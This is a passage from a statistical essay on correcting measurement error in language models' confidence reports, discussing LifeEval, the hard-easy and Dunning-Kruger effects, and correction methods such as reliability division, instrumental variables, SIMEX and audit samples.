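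The models' guesses were good, with average chances of success between 48.4% and 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. Their confidence did not follow difficulty nearly as well. With a 1-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. From the 1-year margin to the 20-year margin, the chance of success rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

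The hard-easy coefficient in the next table is the slope of overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means overconfidence was unrelated to difficulty, and 1 means, roughly, that confidence did not respond to difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average chance of success | Hard-easy coefficient | Reports in multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.168 | 61.1% |
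| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 90.1% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 98.8% |
| **Chat models** | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.732 | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 100% |
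| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 100% |

The coefficient for Claude Haiku 3 implies that its average confidence stayed near 80% whether the margin was 1 year or 20. DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed difficulty almost one for one. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

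All 11 models are now old, and some may have learned the life tables in training. To check, Michael's group had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' explanations, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22.3% of them. The share was above 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among answers with no such evidence, the average coefficients were almost the same as before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. Some models had few such answers, including o3, which had only 36 and whose coefficient rose to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better check, because 692 of its 751 answers showed no such evidence, and its coefficient on those was 0.177.

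Rounding can't explain the effect. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, no report moves by more than 2.5 points, while average confidence at the hardest level was about 25 points too high. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a small coefficient even though nine in ten of its reports were multiples of 5%. A high share of round numbers may mean that a model reuses a few familiar values instead of estimating each chance, but the figures don't show whether this happened.

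### Does noise explain the LifeEval results?

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. They also say that confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, and they appear to treat the two claims as equivalent. They did not test the explanation separately, so the argument that follows is an inference from their design and published figures.

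LifeEval avoids the artefact created by the shared term. The researchers calculated both the chance of success and the difficulty from the life tables instead of counting right answers. A lucky run therefore can't make a model look both more accurate and less overconfident, and the regression has no noisy predictor.

The confidence reports may still contain random error, but in this regression that error is part of the outcome, where classical noise doesn't bias the slope. It would therefore leave the hard-easy coefficient at zero. There was probably little random error anyway, because the researchers used greedy decoding for every model except o3.

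The ends of the scale still matter, since a true chance of 9.6% leaves more room for errors above it than below. For a rough estimate, we can assume that every question at the hardest level has exactly that chance, and that reports below 0 become 0 and reports above 1 become 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average report at a 9.6% chance | Average report at a 92.0% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Juslin's estimate for people) | 12% | 90% |
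| 0.95 | 34% | 66% |
| **Observed in LifeEval** | 34.2% | 80.5% |

Noise as large as Juslin's group found in people would raise the average report on the hardest questions by only two points. The noise would have to be nearly as large as the whole scale to match the observed 34%. Noise that large would also push confidence on the easiest questions far below the observed level and leave the reports only weakly related to the true chance of a correct answer.

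The main cause must therefore be that confidence falls as questions get harder, but not by enough. In the report's general formula, X = a + bT + E, this means b is below 1. If the models' guesses are close to the best possible, b is about 1 minus the hard-easy coefficient, or 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models.

Noise could still be behind the weak response if it affects the model's estimate of difficulty before the model chooses a report. A good forecaster would allow for that noise, which gives the Berkson case of compressed but calibrated reports. The slope of confidence on the true chance is then the square of their correlation, so the hard-easy coefficient should be

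1 − r²

This gives 0.12 for the reasoning models, whose correlation is 0.94, and 0.77 for the chat models, whose correlation is 0.48. The observed coefficients are 0.168 and 0.732. These figures are averages over different models, so the close agreement for the chat models could be a coincidence.

The Berkson description, which treats stated confidence as a best forecast, is plausible for the reasoning models. Their average confidence was within a percentage point of their average chance of success, and their average calibration error was only 0.037. It fits the chat models less well, because their average confidence was almost 14 points too high and a best forecast would be right on average. Claude Haiku 3 is the clearest exception. A forecaster with no information about difficulty would always report the average chance of success, about 53%, rather than Haiku 3's 80%.

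The distinction affects whether the slope needs correcting. Attenuation flattens the slope of correctness on confidence, whereas the hard-easy effect comes from a shallow slope of confidence on correctness. The product of these two slopes is r². For the reasoning models, r is 0.94 and the slope of confidence on correctness is 0.83, so the slope of correctness on confidence is about 0.94² / 0.83, or 1.06, which is not flattened despite the hard-easy effect. A researcher who took the effect as evidence of noise and raised the slope would make the forecasts worse.

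Lifespan questions are unusual because the prompt contains the information that makes them easy or hard. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not generalize. In ordinary questions, a model has to recognize difficulty from its own knowledge, so its confidence might respond even less to difficulty. GPT-4o's results on the logic puzzles and reading questions are consistent with this. The gaps of 50 points on the puzzles and 14 on the reading questions are too large to be luck, because the standard errors of its accuracy were about five and two points.

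### Less skilled and more overconfident

The same statistical problem arises when researchers compare people or models instead of questions. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that low performers greatly overestimate their own performance, while high performers judge theirs more accurately. They argued that people need the same skills to do a task and to recognize when they have done it badly. Critics replied that luck on the test could produce this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

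Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, explain how luck could produce this pattern. A test score is skill plus luck. Overestimation is the score a person expects minus the score they get, so good luck raises the score and lowers overestimation by the same amount. If skill and overconfidence are unrelated and luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the slope of overestimation on the score is −0.5.

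To measure the real relationship, they asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, from 0 to 10, in an exam four weeks later. An accurate prediction could win a voucher. The 67 students in the final sample expected an average of 7.07 and received 6.45. An ordinary regression gave a slope of −0.77, so each extra grade point went with 0.77 points less overestimation.

Feld and colleagues then used the students' first-year grade average as an instrument, a second measure of skill whose errors should be unrelated to luck in the exam. This weakened the slope to −0.60. Less skilled students really were more overconfident, but luck had exaggerated the difference.

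This is attenuation in another form. Adding 1 to each slope gives the slope of expected grades on skill, which is 0.40 with the instrument and 0.23 without it. Dividing the second by the first implies a reliability of about 0.58 for the exam grade. The noisy predictor here is performance, whereas in most studies of language models it is confidence.

Earlier attempts to correct for luck show how a correction can fail. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller measured skill with one test and overestimation with another, and found no Dunning-Kruger effect. Feld's group points out that scores on Krueger and Mueller's two difficult tests correlated at only 0.17, so noise in the skill measure may have hidden the effect. Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues used one test to measure both, then divided the slope by the test's reliability. This makes the slope steeper, but the luck shared by score and overestimation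 has already made it too steep. In Feld's data, the correction would change the slope from −0.77 to −1.33, which would mean that more skilled students expected lower grades.

Long tests can make luck unimportant for language models. In Michael's results on the 86 logic puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points, while o3 got 97% right and was underconfident by 15. Based on the published averages for all 11 models, confidence rises by about 0.27 points for each point of accuracy. Luck accounts for only about 2% of the variance in accuracy between models, so correcting for it would barely change the 0.27 figure. The models fit a Dunning-Kruger pattern, but this doesn't show whether poor skill causes poor self-assessment, because models that all state fairly high confidence, whatever their ability, would produce the same pattern.

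*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looked for this pattern in six models answering multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3 overestimated their performance more than GPT-4o did. Models were also more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript. The paper does not settle whether the cause is cognitive or purely statistical.

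The plots of confidence against accuracy support these findings better than the reported correlations do. For the correlations, the researchers defined overestimation as the model's stated confidence minus a relative confidence score, obtained by repeatedly asking the model which of two questions it was more confident about answering. This difference rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.775), but it doesn't measure how far confidence exceeds accuracy, because the researchers scaled the relative scores from 0 for the lowest question to 1 for the highest, whatever share of the questions the model could answer.

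The paper also reports identical correlations and p-values for its comparisons of 37 languages and of six models. This must be an error, because a rank correlation across only six models cannot produce a p-value as small as 0.00000002.

The researchers did not correct for accuracy appearing on both axes, but this probably matters little for most languages. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 1.6 points. Ceylon had only 90 questions, so its standard error could be as high as five points, and a model could look overconfident there partly through bad luck. The rarest languages generally had the fewest questions, so luck could most distort the results for the languages supposed to show the strongest effect.

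## Which corrections can be trusted for model self-reports?

To recover the slope on the true value, a researcher has to estimate how much of the variation in stated confidence is error. Most correction methods rely on repeated reports, which a researcher can collect from a language model as often as needed. But repeated reports reveal only the error that changes from one report to the next.

### Dividing by reliability, and averaging

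Noise multiplies the slope by λ, so dividing the fitted slope by λ reverses the flattening. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes the usual procedure, which needs several reports on each answer. The researcher calculates the variance among the reports on each answer and averages it over all answers. This average estimates the error variance, and

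λ = (Var(X) − error variance) / Var(X)

In the running example, λ is (0.0325 − 0.0100) / 0.0325, or 0.69, and dividing the slope by λ brings it back to 1. For a correlation, the divisor is the square root of λ.

The correction enlarges the slope and its standard error by the same factor. With 1,000 answers, a slope of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.07 becomes a slope of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.11. Allowing for uncertainty in λ would enlarge the standard error further. The correction therefore can't turn weak evidence of a relationship into strong evidence.

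For logistic regression, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes dividing by λ as a first-order approximation that may over-correct when the outcome is strongly non-linear. Dividing by λ can also under-correct, as in the earlier example with a logistic slope of 20. Noise reduced the estimated slope there to 49% of its true value, and dividing by 0.69 raises it only to 71%.

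The researcher can instead use the average of several reports as the predictor. If the errors are independent, the average of ten reports has a tenth of the error variance of a single report, and the slope rises from 0.69 to 0.96. Averaging takes more calls to the model, but it makes the confidence for each answer less noisy, which raises AUROC, while dividing by λ changes only the estimated slope.

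### Error that the model repeats

Both methods assume that the errors in different reports on the same answer are independent. Suppose instead that 0.007 of the 0.010 error variance repeats at every asking. The model might rate one particular answer 0.08 too high each time and another 0.08 too low. Only the remaining 0.003 varies between reports, so the repeating error looks like part of the signal:

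retest reliability = (0.0225 + 0.007) / 0.0325 = 0.91

corrected slope = 0.69 / 0.91 = 0.76

The true slope is still 1. The table adds two cases in which the repeating error is also higher on wrong answers.

| Error in the reports | Raw slope | Retest reliability | Slope divided by reliability | Slope on the average of ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
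| 0.007 of 0.010 repeats | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus reports 0.05 higher on wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus reports 0.15 higher on wrong answers | −0.06 | 0.92 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The retest reliability is misleading because it rises as more of the error repeats. If all the error repeated, as it would under greedy decoding, the reliability would be 1 and the correction would leave the slope at 0.69.

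The 0.76 is still the correct slope on the true score. It falls short only as an estimate of the slope on latent confidence.

When the error is higher on wrong answers, dividing the raw slope by λ doesn't correct it, even if λ is known exactly. If the error is 0.05 higher on wrong answers, T accounts for 68% of the variance in the reports, and dividing the raw slope of 0.43 by 0.68 gives only 0.63. If it is 0.15 higher, the raw slope is negative, and dividing it by any positive number leaves it negative.

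### What ten repeated judgments are worth

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) measured how strongly a model's errors repeat. They asked seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 verdicts in all. People had already labeled every answer, so the researchers could compare verdicts on answers with the same correct label.

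If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, given its label, then k verdicts contain as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further repetition would hardly help. With the original prompt, the least repetitive model's ten verdicts were worth 1.81, twenty would be worth 1.89, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.99.

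A standard statistical model that treats the judges' verdicts as independent underestimated their total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Adding a parameter for the correlation between verdicts made the statistical model much better, but it still failed when a judge accepted wrong answers as often as right ones.

The values of ρ come from right-or-wrong verdicts, so they don't transfer to stated confidence, and Zhang and Martinez don't claim they hold even for other classification tasks. The formula does transfer. In the running example with repeating error, two errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.7, so ten reports are worth 1.37 independent ones. If the full range of ρ, from 0.50 to 0.93, applied to that example, dividing by the retest reliability would give slopes from 0.82 down to 0.71.

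The method of measuring ρ does not carry over to confidence reports because it requires known true values. Human labels supply these for verdicts, but nobody knows the true value of a confidence report. If a researcher grouped answers by grade instead, real differences in T among the right answers would look like shared error.

The study also used a self-report more like confidence. Under one prompt, the judges also rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with the judges' errors at only 0.18 to 0.31, and adjusting for them removed at most 35% of the excess variation that made verdicts repeat.

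### A second report as an instrument

Economists often correct for noise with an instrument, as Feld and colleagues did with students' earlier grades. With two confidence reports on each answer, X₁ and X₂, the estimate is

slope = Cov(X₂, Y) / Cov(X₂, X₁)

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed obviously related instrumental variables, a method that uses each measurement as the instrument for the other and combines the two estimates. They applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students and found that the results of three classic experiments changed substantially.

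If both reports have the same variance, the formula is equivalent to dividing by their correlation. Error that repeats across the reports therefore biases the result in the same way, and the estimate in the running example is again 0.76. The formula's advantage is that the second report can be noisier than the first or use a different scale. If X₂ is a verbal rating that compresses the scale by half, the numerator and denominator both halve and the slope stays the same.

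Standardizing the reports also inflates the instrumental-variable estimate, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains. In the running example, accuracy rises by 0.15 for each standard deviation of T. If the researcher first rescales both reports to a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 0.18, because the reports' standard deviation includes noise. Multiplying the estimate by the square root of the correlation between the reports brings it back to 0.15.

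*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applied the method to scores from language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 work tasks by how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated a fifth of the same tasks. In a regression explaining wages, the coefficient on Haiku's scores was 0.080. Using Sonnet's scores as the instrument raised it to 0.100.

Two results weaken Espinal Maya's claim that the 25% rise is direct evidence of classical error. The paper's reliability estimate of 0.88 implies a coefficient of 0.091, and a second coefficient in the same regression, which should also have grown, fell from 0.048 to 0.041.

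The larger doubt is whether the models' errors are independent. On 114 tasks that three models scored, the two Claude models' scores correlated at 0.77, while their correlations with GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.41 and 0.31. The paper concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. But the high correlation may come from shared errors, which would bias the estimate however large the sample. Noise in the instrument would only make the estimate less precise.

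For confidence reports, switching to another developer's model creates a different bias. The second model may have information the first one lacks, so its confidence can help predict correctness even among answers with the same latent confidence T in the first model. Suppose the second model's reports follow T as closely as the first model's but are also 0.05 higher on right answers than on wrong ones with the same T. The estimated slope would then be 1.37 instead of 1.

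### Borrowing the report on a similar question

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, August 2026) proposes taking the instrument from a different item. The researcher splits the data randomly in two, matches each item in one half with the most similar item in the other, and uses the matched item's score as the instrument. For confidence, the researcher might match a question about a river in Slovenia with one about a river in Croatia and use the model's stated confidence on the Croatian question as the instrument.

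The method has an advantage over asking the same question again. An error specific to one answer doesn't affect the report on another question, even if the error repeats every time the question is asked or is higher when the answer is wrong. If all the error were of this kind, the method would recover a slope of 1 in every row of the table above.

This correction fails when similar questions share an error, for instance because a model is overconfident about geography in general. Suppose matched questions share half the variance of T and all of the repeating error. The estimate is then 0.01125 / (0.01125 + 0.007), or 0.62, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.69. Canen and Enamorado simulated this kind of shared error with 20,000 documents and a true coefficient of −2. With independent errors and moderate noise, the correction reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.68 to 0.17.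 With shared errors, the typical error fell only from 1.01 to 0.92.

The resulting slope also describes differences between kinds of question. A model that stated lower confidence on topics it was bad at, but was no more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones within a topic, could still get a corrected slope of 1.

The method enlarged most of the published estimates that Canen and Enamorado revisited. In one of these studies, Ash, Krümmel and Slapin used a topic model to score how closely each of 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments resembled women's speeches. Higher scores were associated with less applause, and the correction strengthened the coefficient by 38%, from −0.100 to −0.138. In Lin's study of political risk and Chinese companies' spending on poverty relief, the main coefficient rose by about 30%, from 0.016 to 0.021.

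Neither result is clear evidence of attenuation. Reliability is a property of the predictor, so correcting for classical noise should enlarge the coefficients for all the parliamentary reactions by roughly the same factor. But the coefficient for malicious laughter more than doubled, while the one for any reaction hardly changed. Given the standard errors, that difference is too large to be due to chance. In the Chinese study, the increase of 0.005 is smaller than the corrected estimate's standard error of 0.007.

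### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the slope that reports without measurement error would give. The researcher adds random noise to the reports, usually with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the estimated error variance, and averages the slopes from about 100 simulations at each level. The researcher then extends the trend in these averages back past the original data to the point of zero error.

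In the running example, the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.60, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.43 as the noise grows. The estimate depends on the curve the researcher fits to these five values. Extrapolating back with a straight line gives 0.81, with a parabola 0.92, and with the exact formula for attenuation 1.

SIMEX suits logistic regression and other models that have no simple correction. However, as *Does Timing Matter?* points out, it is limited by how well the researcher can estimate the error variance and specify the form of the error. A researcher who took the variance of 0.003 from repeated reports would get 0.76 even with the right curve. The form of the error is also a problem for stated confidence, because added noise would push many reports of 0.95 above 1, which the model's own error can't do.

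In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) studied which features of a response in a research interview predicted its contribution to the study's findings. They used SIMEX to correct for noise in GPT-5.4's ratings of 16,940 responses, and set the noise level according to the agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters. The correction raised the coefficient on relevance to the research question from 0.922 to 1.320 and lowered the coefficient on spontaneity from 0.093 to 0.002.

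Correcting for measurement error can shrink a coefficient when several related predictors contain noise. If one predictor measures its target badly, some of its effect is attributed to a related predictor, and correction reassigns that part to the first. The same could happen in a study that predicts correctness from both stated confidence and token probability. Noise in stated confidence would make token probability look more important than it is.

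SIMEX could not correct another likely error in the interview study. GPT-5.4 rated both the outcome and most of the predictors, so an irrelevant feature of a response could have made its scores too high on both. That would strengthen the estimated relationships, and SIMEX would strengthen them further.

### A sample with trusted measurements

Ludwig and colleagues recommend correcting estimates without making assumptions about the error. The researcher measures a small random sample with a trusted method, compares the results with the language model's output, and uses the differences to correct the estimate from the full data. This works even if the errors repeat, depend on the true value or are correlated with the outcome. The combined estimate is often more precise than one from the trusted sample alone.

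The researcher can correct the covariance and the variance in the slope formula separately. In the running example with reports 0.05 higher on wrong answers, Cov(X, Y) is 0.0143 instead of 0.0225, and Var(X) is 0.0329 instead of 0.0225. A trusted sample would reveal both differences, and correcting for them gives a slope of 1.

The method requires a procedure that researchers would apply to every item if resources allowed, which for Ludwig and colleagues is an expert carefully reading each text. No such procedure exists for latent confidence. Researchers can use a probe to read a signal from a model's activations, but they usually train the probe to predict correctness, so its output is another forecast of the outcome rather than a trusted measure of the confidence the model's report should express.

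The actual chance of a right answer is easier to measure in special cases, such as the lifespan questions in LifeEval, where life tables supplied it. For ordinary questions, a researcher could count how often the model is right over many attempts, but ten attempts are too few. At a true chance of 0.75, the share of right answers in ten attempts has a standard error of 0.14, almost as large as the spread of true values in the running example. With 100 attempts, the standard error is 0.04. Even then, the share estimates the model's chance of getting the question right, which may differ from the chance that the particular answer it rated is right.

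Correctness is the best candidate for a trusted measurement, because people can look up the facts. A validation sample is therefore more useful for correcting the grades than for correcting the confidence reports.

### Reliable self-reports that don't match behavior

Correction can achieve little when self-reports are consistent but wrong, as a study of models' personality traits shows. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five traits, each with a reliability of at least 0.93, measured by how well its items agreed.

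The models also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same traits. The table compares the self-reports with these ratings across the 25 models.

| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
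| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Correction raised the average correlation only from 0.09 to 0.15. Four of the five relationships stayed weak, and two of them had the wrong sign. Verbosity was the exception, but the 95% confidence interval for its raw correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The same correction widens that interval to about −0.3 to 1.3, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

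Contreras describes the correction as covering both measures, but dividing only by the square root of the human ratings' reliability reproduces every corrected figure to within 0.01. The self-reports were so consistent that correcting for their unreliability could raise a correlation by at most 4%. That consistency depended on the format. When the models chose among responses to short scenarios instead of rating statements, the new scores ranked the models in an unrelated order, and their average correlation with the original scores was −0.07.

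These reports describe general traits and are compared across models, so the figures don't directly measure confidence in individual answers. But they are a real case of the problem in the running example, where reliability is so high that a correction changes almost nothing.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, hold that models have no subject-level equivalent of human reliability. They gave 14 Llama and Qwen models 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict each student's answers to six others. The larger models exaggerated the correlations between questionnaires. To check whether noise in the students' answers explained this, the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, but not the models'.

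The objection has some force for random error, because the study always used each model's most probable answer, which would be the same on a second attempt. But reliability can also mean agreement among different items that measure the same thing, and a researcher could calculate that for 272 simulated students as easily as for real ones. The objection has even less force for stated confidence within one model, because λ then describes differences between answers and doesn't require a population of subjects.

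The same study shows how much a correction can depend on poor reliability estimates. Hsu and colleagues regressed the models' correlations on the corrected human ones. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slope ranged from 1.19 to 1.39 with seven whole questionnaires, but from 0.62 to 0.92 with 16 subscales, so the result changed from exaggerating the human correlations to understating them. Some subscales had only two items, and their estimated reliabilities were as low as 0.30. Correcting the correlation between two measures with reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.60 multiplies it by 2.4.

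### A design for a new study

To correct the slope for stated confidence, a researcher should first have the model answer about 2,000 questions once, then store the answers and ask for confidence in them in separate calls. If the reports vary as much as those in the running example, 2,000 answers give the raw slope a standard error of about 0.05. If the reports had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.18, so testing a saturated model requires many more questions or a different response format.

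For each answer, the researcher collects five reports under each of four wordings, or 40,000 short calls in all. The researcher should use the same scale and ask for the same thing in every wording. In a test by Espinal Maya, four wordings of the scoring prompt produced rankings with absolute correlations from 0.33 to 0.77, partly because some of the wordings were about different things. The temperature should match the setting in which people will use the model. Under greedy decoding, repeating an identical call five times is wasteful, and it is better to use those calls for more wordings.

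Reports share wording-specific error only when they use the same wording. The researcher can therefore divide Cov(X, Y) by three different quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.004 of the 0.007 in repeating error is specific to a wording and the other 0.003 appears under every wording.

| Divisor | What the slope describes | Slope in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of single reports | Accuracy at the number a user sees | 0.69 |
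| Covariance of reports under the same wording | Accuracy and the average report under one prompt | 0.76 |
| Covariance of reports under different wordings | Accuracy and what the four prompts have in common | 0.88 |

The remaining distance to 1 comes from error that all four wordings share. To estimate that error, the researcher could add a few hundred questions whose chance of success can be calculated, like those in LifeEval. The researcher could trust the estimate only for questions of that kind.

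The grades need an audit. People who can't see the stated confidence should look up the facts for a random sample of, say, 400 answers, including both those marked right and those marked wrong. The corrected slope is then

slope with automatic grades + Cov(X, audited grade − automatic grade) / Var(X)

where the covariance comes from the audited answers. This works even if the grader's mistakes follow the model's confidence. If 5% of the automatic grades are wrong, the added term has a standard error of about 0.06, so the audit limits the precision of the result as much as the number of questions does. For the two corrected slopes, the researcher applies the same adjustment to Cov(X, Y) before dividing.

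More judgments from the same model judge are a poor substitute for an audit, since they tend to repeat its mistakes. A human audit is also safer than an audit by a second model. In the personality study, models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings.

The published results should give the raw slope and both corrected slopes, along with AUROC, the spread of the reports and the share of unreadable reports under each wording. Researchers can get confidence intervals by resampling the questions and recalculating everything each time, including the divisors, so that the intervals for the slopes reflect uncertainty about reliability. Deciding on the wordings and divisors before looking at the grades also helps, because a researcher with three slopes may be tempted to emphasize the steepest.
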